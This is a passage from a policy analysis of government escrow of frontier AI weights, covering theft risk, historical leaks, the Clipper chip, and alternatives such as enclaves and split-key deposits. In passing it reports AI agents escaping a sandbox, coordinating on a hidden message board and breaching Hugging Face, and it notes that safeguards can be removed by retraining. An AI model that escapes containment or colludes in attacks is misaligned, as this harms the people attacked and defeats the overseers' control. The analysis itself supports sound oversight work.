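If both sites run the same flawed software, one attack may succeed at both, so the two risks overlap and the total risk falls. With these figures, the total stays between 5% and 8% however much the risks overlap. A new connection between the sites can raise the risk at each of them, in which case these limits no longer apply.

Storing several developers' models in one vault makes it more likely that all of them will be stolen at once. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% annual risk of theft, and they share a vault with a 3% annual risk of a break-in that would expose all four models. The vault raises the chance of losing at least one model in a year only from 18.5% to 21%, but it raises the chance of losing all four from about one in 160,000 to about 3%. A vault with four frontier models would also attract more capable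 thieves than a vault with one, so 3% is probably too low.

Security help from the state could offset the extra risk. In this example, it would have to cut the developer's own risk to about 2.1% for the two copies together to be as safe as the developer's copy was alone. But the state could give the same help without taking a copy, so the help is an argument for a deposit only if the developer can't get it any other way.

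### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

A thief who returns stolen model weights can still keep a copy. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, the thief might even be able to work out the model's architecture from the weights, and would then need only the computing power to run the model. The developer can't monitor, correct or switch off a model that runs on someone else's private servers.

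Someone who steals the model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. This takes only minutes, according to UK AI Security Institute findings cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) contrasts this with using prompts to trick a public chatbot, which may produce unsafe behaviour temporarily but doesn't give anyone a permanently unrestricted copy.

Some of the damage from a leak is limited because the model soon goes out of date. Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September 2026. A company that can do this well has less reason to steal weights. But a criminal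 gang usually can't train a large model, so stolen weights would give it new abilities. And a model that can break into hospital computers stays dangerous for as long as hospitals use the vulnerable equipment, even if better models come out.

### RAND's five security levels

AI companies and their critics often describe the security of weights using a scale that RAND developed after interviewing about 30 experts. Each level specifies which attackers a system can probably stop.

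| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

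RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including finding a less secure copy. If a developer at security level 4 (SL4) deposits its model with an agency at SL3, thieves will target the agency's copy. RAND therefore recommends that organisations at SL2 and above keep their copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

Some of RAND's experts thought the weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. If a developer followed the stricter advice, a regulator's team of 25 could roughly double the number of people a thief might bribe or threaten.

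In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. SL5 would require keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. A custodian has an advantage over the developer, which has to run the model on computers that the public can reach. The custodian has no customers and can leave the weights on a disconnected disk. It loses some of this advantage each time officials load the model to test it, and most of it if an agency uses the model every day.

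*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay by one author, estimates that the leading AI companies are at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to foreign intelligence services. Security differs between companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers promise to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. There is no comparable public rating for a government custodian. A site approved for top-secret intelligence would meet one of RAND's SL5 requirements, but the ordinary offices of a civilian regulator would not.

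Source code needs separate protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 ways to steal such techniques and notes that a few lines of code, or one look at a screen, can reveal some of the techniques. A guard who has a reasonable chance of noticing two terabytes of weights leaving a building has little chance of noticing that an inspector has memorized an idea. The main protection the paper recommends is dividing the information so that few people see all of it, whereas a full escrow deposit gathers the code, training logs and documentation in one place.

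### Thefts from governments

In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen some of its most sensitive files, personnel and background-check records on about 22 million people, from the Office of Personnel Management. Officials linked the hackers to China.

Two thefts from intelligence agencies are closer to the case of AI weights, because the thieves took working tools. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Other attackers soon used one of them in two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. According to RAND's figures, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion or more in damage. The NSA could not take the tools back, and a Microsoft update that blocked the attack did not protect people who hadn't installed it.

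Also in 2016, a CIA programmer named Joshua Schulte stole a large part of the agency's hacking tools and gave them to WikiLeaks. A CIA review estimated that he might have taken as much as 34 terabytes, enough to hold 17 copies of a trillion-weight model. It also concluded that the agency might never have learned of the theft if WikiLeaks hadn't published the material. A custodian could therefore keep reporting for years that a deposited model was safe after a foreign government had obtained a copy.

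A flaw can also expose the government and its suppliers together. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a back door in network software made by SolarWinds. The hackers used it to enter about nine federal agencies and around 100 companies. Their victims included Microsoft and the Department of Energy, which would hold the weights under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The department said the intruders reached only its business networks, not the systems that handle nuclear weapons work.

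These cases don't give a yearly probability of a leak, because they are famous for their enormous losses and nobody publishes a list of the secrets governments have kept. They do show that an assurance that the government would guard its copy like a nuclear secret isn't enough, since the NSA and CIA presumably guarded their hacking tools with great care and still lost them.

### Security failures at AI companies

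AI companies have had many security failures too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026 a configuration mistake at Anthropic revealed information about its Mythos Preview model before the planned announcement, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group began using Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched the model to a small set of approved users.

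There is no indication that anyone in these incidents obtained model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both can be true if "theft" means a break-in. A copy of Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, after Meta had sent the model to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

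Both models seem to have leaked through people who had received them legitimately. A government custodian would also be a legitimate recipient, but fewer people would be involved and the penalties for a leak would be much heavier.

The models themselves have become a security problem. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A day earlier, it had described how an unreleased model escaped a sandbox, an enclosed test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A regulator testing such a model would need to contain it as well as protect it from theft. Developers have more practice at containment than any agency, but that practice didn't prevent these two failures.

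At least one frontier model has already gone to a government site. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3. An article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reported that an OpenAI representative had brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. No leak from Venado has been publicly reported. However, the developer supplied the model willingly and it runs on one isolated machine, so this is about the easiest case in which to prevent leaks and misuse.

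### The Clipper chip and key escrow

The American government had a long argument about escrow in the 1990s, when the material in question was encryption keys. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The NSA designed the chip and kept its method secret. Access for the police would have worked like this:

1. Each chip has its own key. The government splits the key in two and gives the halves to different agencies, NIST and a part of the Treasury.
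2. With every call, the chip sends a short block of data that identifies it.
3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap use that block to find out which chip made the call.
4. The two agencies release their halves of the key, and the police decrypt the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the Clipper chip's key escrow system. The receiving chip tested each identifying block with a checksum with only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until a false one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the equipment Blaze tested. The call would then go through with full encryption, but the police could not find the right key. A developer that deposited the wrong version of a model would similarly defeat a public custodian.

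Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, Ronald Rivest and Whitfield Diffie, set out the wider objections in 1997. They argued that any system that gives the police a way in also gives one to thieves and corrupt officials, and that a store of many people's keys would be an extremely attractive target. They also pointed out that nobody had built a secure system on the scale required, with millions of users, thousands of police forces and access at any hour.

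Louis Freeh, then the FBI's director, replied that the police needed wiretaps against terrorists, kidnappers and drug traffickers, and that unbreakable encryption would make court orders worthless. On this view, escrow only preserved a power the state already had, with a court order and two separate agencies as protection. Freeh's point about crime was reasonable, but it doesn't answer the engineering objection, because a court order restrains honest police officers but doesn't stop hackers.

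Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government had largely given up on the chip by 1996. The researchers' concerns gained support in 2024, when the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders.

Scale is a much weaker objection to escrow of AI weights than it was to escrow of encryption keys. Weight escrow would involve a handful of developers instead of millions of telephones. Police wanted encryption keys quickly and often, whereas a custodian of weights might open a deposit once a year or never, and could keep it offline and require several people to unlock it.

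The objection that escrow creates attractive targets is at least as strong for model weights as for encryption keys, and the harm is harder to undo. The owner of a stolen key can replace it and protect future calls, but a developer can't change weights that a thief already has. RAND's SL5 benchmark also bars any alternative way to gain access or retrieve a key, so a developer that gave a regulator a second key to its encrypted weights would fail that requirement.

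### Use beyond the stated purpose

Even a perfectly secure custodian could misuse the deposit. An agency might collect a model for safety testing and then run it for its ordinary work. The deposit gives the agency a working copy, and almost any agency could find a use for a frontier model. The developer can't see what officials do on their own machines, so the agency could be fairly confident that nobody outside would notice.

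Later governments may also drop the original promise. The US Census Bureau had promised to keep people's answers confidential, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942. The next year the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C.

Defenders of a deposit can reply that the law could limit its use and require a log of every access. The FBI's record partly supports them. According to a court opinion released in 2023, the bureau had improperly searched a database of intercepted communications more than 278,000 times, including for donors to a political candidate. The rules did not prevent these searches, but auditors discovered them through the search log, and the FBI then tightened its procedures. A log would similarly deter casual misuse of a model, provided that someone outside the agency reads it.

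### Unrestricted models, hacking and surveillance

If a regulator removes a model's safeguards for testing, the stripped copy is the one that would do the most harm if it leaked. Developers also keep such versions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists models without safeguards, and models trained to bring out dangerous abilities, among those that companies should protect most heavily. A regulator that makes its own stripped copy adds to an existing risk, but it could reduce the added risk by deleting the copy after each test.

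The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and its director decides which models qualify for early government access. The worry is that the agency could use a model to find flaws in common software and keep them secret for its own hacking operations. It has done this without AI. It reportedly used the flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before warning Microsoft.

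There are two replies to the concern that an agency could use its copy of a model for hacking. The first is that intelligence agencies have lawful reasons to hack foreign targets, and their rivals will use AI for the same purpose. The second is that an agency doesn't need the weights for this if a developer gives it an account with the filters turned off. That's true, but a developer can usually see how much the agency uses the account and can close it, which it can't do once the agency has its own copy.

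The surveillance argument is that a model could read all of the millions of messages a government intercepts. Governments have never had enough analysts to do this, and the shortage protects people whom the law doesn't. Anthropic made a similar point in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The best reply is that elected lawmakers should set this limit, rather than a company through its terms of service. That principle is persuasive, but Congress hasn't yet written the limit, so for now a government copy without contractual terms would be subject to very few restrictions.

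### Favours to allies and rival firms

Officials who control access to a valuable model can reward their friends. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who blocks one company's new model while approving a competitor's model, perhaps from a company in which the president's family has invested. The danger is greatest when the rules are secret, because outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made for security or as a favour.

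Some of those conditions already exist without any deposit. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August 2026. The government had published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy also notes a report that the administration told its AI testing centre to stop publishing assessments. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but wants published thresholds, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal. There is no public evidence that officials chose the organisations for political reasons.

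If a government owned part of an AI company, it would have a financial reason to favour that company, and escrow deposits would let officials do so by passing on rivals' secrets. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites reports that senior officials have discussed acquiring shares in AI firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It also points to US Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant. An official could help a favoured company without sending it any weights, by hinting at which training method had worked for a competitor. Such a hint might be worth a great deal, and it would be hard to prove that it came from the deposit.

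The R Street Institute argues mainly against nationalisation, but its concern about regulatory capture also applies to sealed deposits. A regulator that depends on a few developers for deposits, technical help and future jobs may come to protect them from newcomers. The institute's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes so much in the airlines' interest that Congress eventually abolished it. Much of the institute's other reasoning doesn't apply to a sealed deposit, which would leave companies free to compete.

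### Concentrated power, public and private

The most serious argument about misuse concerns a government that wants to escape legal limits altogether. It goes roughly like this:

1. A government that breaks the law on a large scale needs many people to help it, such as analysts, police officers and soldiers, and some of them may refuse.
2. Capable models can do part of that work, and they stop refusing once someone removes their safeguards.
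3. A government with its own copy can run the model without the developer's consent.
4. A deposit therefore removes one of the checks on an unlawful government.

The first two steps are plausible, though current models can replace an analyst much more easily than a soldier. The third is weaker because weights alone aren't enough. A custodian with one server could test a frontier model but couldn't use it to surveil a whole country. That would also take thousands of chips and people to run them, and a government with those resources might be able to buy or download a model almost as good. A deposit matters most when every leading developer has refused to help and the government already has the chips.

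Supporters of government access reply that private control carries the same dangers with less accountability. A company can remove its model's safeguards, use the model to spy on people or hack competitors, and give better service to politicians it favours. Voters can't remove its directors, and it generally isn't subject to freedom-of-information laws or constitutional limits on searches.

The companies' record gives this reply some support. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its reviewers did distinguish between companies, giving Anthropic the highest overall grade. They also flagged the industry's move into military work as an emerging danger. A private company therefore can't be relied on to keep its models away from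 the uses that critics fear from a state.

Critics of state control answer that a company has no army or prisons, and that its customers can go to a competitor. This difference is real, at least while there are several good competitors. An elected government is formally more accountable than a company, but it can also do people far more harm when that accountability fails. The balance depends on the country, and a deposit law that was safe under independent courts could become dangerous if a government later weakened those courts.

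If the state gets a copy of the model, the company still has its own and can still do everything that supporters of public access worry about. The dangers of private control are therefore a strong reason to inspect companies and limit what they may do, but a weaker reason to give the government a copy, unless officials need it to detect misuse by the company.

### How other governments and companies might respond

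If the United States demanded copies of frontier models, other governments would probably ask for them too. Suppose ten governments each held a copy with a 3% yearly risk of theft. Including the developer's own 5% risk, the chance of at least one theft would be about 30% a year. Some of the ten might also run the intelligence services that the developer was trying to keep out.

If the United States required AI developers to give it copies of their systems, it would be awkward to refuse foreign governments that wanted copies too. In 2015 President Obama criticised a draft Chinese law that would have made technology companies hand over encryption keys, while the FBI was pressing American companies for its own way into encrypted devices. American officials could correctly say that their courts offer better protection than China's, but a foreign government has little reason to accept this as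 grounds for not having a copy.

Other countries already have reasons to want copies. The export controls of June 2026 showed that Washington could cut off access to a model overnight. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) advises governments to keep any open weights they can lawfully obtain, along with the computers to run them, because access to a foreign service can disappear. The advice covers only published models, but a government that takes it seriously and finds those models too weak might well try to force a developer to hand over a secret one.

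Foreign customers might also trust American models less. A European bank could reasonably wonder whether an agency that had studied a model's weights also knew how to manipulate the bank's copy. Clipper had the same problem, since foreign companies did not want to buy phones whose keys were held by the US government.

Developers could respond by withholding models. A company that had to deposit every model before releasing it might keep its best one for internal use, where the public would get no benefit and outsiders would see less of it. It might also stop releasing models in that country. In 2024 Meta declined to release some of its Llama models in the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, though the rules there were much milder than a demand for secret weights. The United States is too large a market for most developers to abandon, but a smaller country would have less leverage.

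## Ways to give access without handing over a copy

A government can avoid some of these dangers if the weights stay with the developer, or if no single body can open the government's copy. The main designs differ in what they let a regulator see, whom each side has to trust, and whether the system remains usable after the developer is gone.

### Inspectors on the developer's premises

In an on-site inspection, the developer provides a workspace and access to its records, staff and models. Inspectors can read logs, run tests and follow up on what they find, but they leave without the files. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, suggests that assessors examine the most sensitive material on monitored company computers or under supervision on the premises.

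The best-documented example came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimated from this material that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

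The main advantage of working on site is being able to ask staff follow-up questions. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the researchers returned for two more days to ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and then for another two because the data was incomplete. They didn't learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent.

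OpenAI also set most of the terms. It chose the dates the investigation covered, limited its scope to seven agreed questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the main model involved. METR stands by its findings but admits that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have less reason for this fear because it would not need an invitation.

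Longer stays by outside evaluators should help. The Decoder reports that METR thinks tracing an incident to its causes in training could take weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Under one, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside the company, studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee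 level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees, though he considers the four organisations credible.

With on-site inspection, the developer has to trust inspectors not to pass on what they remember. The regulator has to trust that the developer is showing inspectors the real system and complete records, although inspectors who stay for months are more likely to notice if it isn't. Inspection fails if the developer shuts inspectors out, goes out of business or never recorded what happened.

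### Remote access through a controlled interface

A regulator's staff could inspect a model from their own office while the developer keeps the weights on its servers. The developer would provide an interface that accepts a limited set of commands. An inspector might use it to run a prompt, see the model's internal activity at one layer, or train a small add-on and test the result. The server runs each command and sends back only the output.

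There is no agreed standard for how much access such an interface should offer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report funded by Google, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" but doesn't define it. The report describes three levels of access. The middle level includes some of the model's internal activity and lets evaluators retrain the model on their own data. The top level includes the weights, so it can work remotely only if the interface stops evaluators from downloading what they examine.

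A limit on outgoing data would slow the theft of a model. If the interface sends at most 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who took over an inspector's account would need 200 days to extract a 2-terabyte model, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. The limit would do much less to prevent distillation, which means training another model on this one's answers, because a billion tokens of answers take up only about 4 gigabytes. The developer therefore has to monitor what inspectors ask for as well as how much data they receive.

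A developer that monitors the questions put to its model also learns what the tests are. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that this problem affects every method that keeps the model on the developer's servers. The developer could train its next model to pass the tests, perhaps by accident if the questions ended up in the training data.

The regulator must also trust that the interface connects to the right model. A dishonest developer could substitute a safer model, or return the answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues simulated the second deception using 1,500 small classifiers and found that access to the model's internals was decisive in detecting it. But a frontier model is far more complicated than these classifiers, and a developer willing to fake answers might also fake the internal activity.

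In the same study, extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access for measuring unfair treatment of two groups. A regulator can therefore sometimes accept a narrower interface in exchange for many more queries, but this trade doesn't remove the developer's ability to switch the interface off.

### Testing inside protected hardware

Secure enclaves, the sealed areas of a computer that can prove what software they are running, offer a way to hide the tests from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

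1. One side rents a protected machine and starts the software that will manage the test.
2. The chip signs a hash of that software, using a secret that its manufacturer built into it. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the hash matches the software they expected.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test questions, both through encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may hide the sensitive parts of its own, but those parts can use only listed functions that can't send data out of the machine.
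5. Once both sides approve, the machine runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute took part in an early trial in 2024. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, it used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of confidential material. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) treats the trial as proof that a government body and an AI company can jointly control an evaluation. The trial did show this, but only with material that neither side needed to keep secret.

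In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model in an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of harmful content in a local context. OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

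*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that the method eliminates the trade-off between protecting the model and protecting the tests. The technical paper is more cautious, saying that an enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the machine's signed report. Some of Google's code also stayed outside the review, because rewriting it with open components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The pilot therefore protected Google's weights better than it protected the evaluators' questions.

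A neutral cloud company would correct much of that imbalance, but the developer would have to trust the company with its weights. Hardware protection is not perfect either. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between the processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a data centre's owner has.

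Scale is another obstacle. The pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the weights of the trillion-weight model described earlier would fill 25 such chips. Trask and colleagues leave large clusters for future work. The regulator would still have to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses.

The method works best for a fixed set of secret questions. It could also run white-box tests if both sides approved the code, but an investigator following a lead would need approval for each new test. At the pace of the 2024 trial, 50 rounds would take about 23 hours, and a developer under investigation would have little reason to hurry.

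### Licensed private auditors

A government can also leave inspection to private auditors it licenses, as the FRONTIER Act would. The developer gives the auditor access by any of the methods above, and the auditor reports to the regulator. The regulator can question the auditor or withdraw its licence, but it doesn't examine the model itself.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version in which a developer that met an approved body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete, so the government could compare their methods. Because developers would prefer the most lenient body, Ball includes safeguards to keep the bodies from competing by lowering their standards.

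Developers may trust a private auditor more than they trust the state. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, warn that developers will stop cooperating with voluntary government testing if they come to expect leaks. Political influence is another worry. The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

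The regulator has to trust an auditor that may depend on the developer's money. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts in 2000 while earning about $27 million from the company for consulting and other work, slightly more than its audit fee. To avoid such conflicts of interest, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control.

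Control over what outside evaluators can publish is already in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control because they feared for their trade secrets. A law could settle this by giving the regulator the evaluators' full report and the public a redacted one.

Auditors can also check only what they can see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that auditors without technical access state explicitly that they offer only limited assurance, as the British board overseeing the inspection of Huawei did. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising the work around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. For instance, if a company claimed that it monitored all internal use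 of its models, evaluators would look for use that the monitoring had missed.

### A deposit that needs several keyholders

In all these designs the developer keeps control of the only usable copy, but a split-key deposit gives some of that control to others. The developer encrypts the model and deposits the encrypted file, then divides the decryption key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it. Any group of fewer than k holders learns nothing about the key. The Clipper chip's escrow was a simple case with two holders, both of whom had to agree.

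Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the usual method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The developer's software picks a random curve that has the value 42 at x = 0, such as y = 42 + 5x + 3x², and gives each holder one point on it:

| Holder | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 1 | 50 |
| Court | 2 | 64 |
| Developer | 3 | 84 |
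| Auditor | 4 | 110 |
| Legislative committee | 5 | 142 |

Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind. The regulator, the court and the developer can combine theirs as 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84, which gives the key, 42. Two points fit a different curve for every possible key, so two holders know no more about the key than an outsider does. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so the size of a share reveals nothing about the key.

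#### Who can open it and who can block it

Four of the ten possible groups of three holders exclude the developer, so the developer can't block release alone, or even with the auditor's help. Blocking release takes three holders, because the remaining two can't open the deposit.

The regulator, the court and the legislative committee can open the deposit over the objections of both private holders. This helps if the developer is hiding something, but it doesn't protect against a government that controls all three. The regulator, the auditor and the committee could also open it without a judge's agreement. The auditor is vulnerable to pressure from both sides, because it may depend on the developer for its fees and on the regulator for its licence.

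A legislature that wanted a judge involved every time could split the key in two stages. The court would hold one half, and any two of the other four holders could rebuild the other half. Only six groups of three could then open the deposit, and each would include the court. But the court could also block release on its own, and if it lost its half, nobody could open the deposit, so a second court would need to hold a backup of that half.

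In the United States, the committee's share might be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress can't overturn an executive decision by its own vote, and a committee that helped decide when to open a company's deposit could face a similar objection. An independent inspector general might be a safer fifth holder.

#### What happens when holders disappear

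If the developer goes bankrupt, the other four can still open the deposit. If the auditor closes too, the remaining three can open it only if they all agree. If one more share disappears, the deposit stays locked forever, so the holders should replace a missing member quickly. While at least three remain, they can issue a new set of shares without ever assembling the whole key, but they must destroy the old ones.

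The choice of k is a trade-off between theft and loss. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of letting its share leak and a separate 10% chance of losing it, independently of the others:

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that enough leak to open the deposit | Chance that too few survive to open it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
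| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five shares to decrypt the file balances the risk of theft against the risk that too many shares are lost, though both risks would be higher if the holders stored their shares with the same software or contractor. A thief would also need the encrypted file. Someone other than the developer must hold a copy of that file, because the shares are worthless if the developer deletes the only copy.

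A split-key deposit needs the same tests as any other, but somebody has to run them before the developer encrypts the model. The holders should also practise recovering a key, in case the developer has handed out bad shares. Once three holders have agreed to open the deposit, splitting the key no longer protects the model, because whoever runs the machine has an ordinary copy.

An enclave could reduce that last risk if the holders sent their shares only to a protected machine running software they had approved. Anthropic describes a related system for its own models, in which a key server controls which machines can decrypt data. The company is also exploring versions in which other parties run independent key servers.

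### Published hashes as dated records

A regulator can establish which model existed on a given date without receiving the model in any form. Before releasing a new version, the developer calculates its hash and publishes the 64-character result in a public log. Each entry also includes a hash of the entry before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later ones. The log is harder to rewrite if independent parties keep copies. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a weekly hash of its customers' records in the *New York Times*, so every library with the newspaper had evidence of what the records contained.

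Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice on March 3 and an investigation begins in June. The investigators find the last hash that the developer published before March 3 and order the developer to produce the matching file. They can examine the file on the developer's premises. If the developer substitutes a safer version, its hash won't match the published one.

A hash reveals nothing useful about a trillion weights, but a rival could guess the text of a short file, such as a standing prompt, and check whether its hash matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping that number for investigators.

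This costs almost nothing and puts no weights at risk, but the regulator has to trust the developer to keep the file. The entry shows that the file existed by that date but not that anyone was using it, so the regulator still needs reports from the serving computers. A law should require developers to keep each version for a fixed period and make it an offence to lose one. Courts could presume that a missing file would have supported the case against the developer.

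### Which purposes need a usable copy

The table compares these designs with a full deposit, in which the government holds a copy that it can open by itself.

| Design | Routine safety review | Investigation after an incident | Continuity after the developer fails | State use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Strong, especially for records and staff | Strong if the records survive | No help | No help |
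| Remote interface | Strong for testing the model | Useful if the old version is still available | No help | Only while the developer agrees |
| Protected hardware | Strong for secret tests | Useful for repeating a test, slow for following leads | No help | No help |
| Private auditors | Strong if independent | Useful, with enough access | No help | No help |
| Published hashes | Confirm the version | Identify the version | No help | No help |
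| Split-key deposit | Little use while sealed | Useful if the developer won't produce the model | Strong if recent and complete | Possible if enough holders agree quickly |
| Full deposit | Strong for the model, weak for the company's conduct | Strong for the model, weak for the company's conduct | Strong if recent and complete | Fastest |

The government doesn't need its own copy of a model for a routine safety review, because inspectors can work where the model already runs. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), California lets developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. Inspectors could do that checking on site, and an enclave could hide the questions that developers shouldn't see in advance.

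After an incident, investigators need the exact version of the model involved, but they can usually examine it at the company if a hash identifies it and the law requires the developer to keep it. If the developer can't or won't produce the model, a split-key deposit can supply a copy without giving the regulator one for everyday use. Investigators also need to know that an incident happened, and according to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law because the law defines a reportable incident narrowly.

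Designs that depend on the developer's servers cannot guarantee continuity, because access ends when the servers shut down. A court-appointed administrator might keep them running for a while, and many customers could switch to another company's model. But if the developer has closed permanently and a hospital system needs that particular model, only a usable copy will keep the service going. A split-key deposit is adequate for this purpose, since a failing company usually gives some warning and the key holders can meet before the service stops.

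In a state emergency, if the developer can still operate, an order for priority service gets the agency a working model much sooner than a deposit would. The agency needs its own copy if the developer can't or won't provide the service, or if the model has to run on a network with no outside connections.

The number of keyholders matters most in an emergency. If three officials must first agree that an emergency exists, they could take days, and a cyberattack might be over by then. A government could shorten the delay by having deputies on call and agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency. Giving one agency the whole key would amount to a full deposit and bring back the risks of theft and misuse that splitting the key was meant to reduce.
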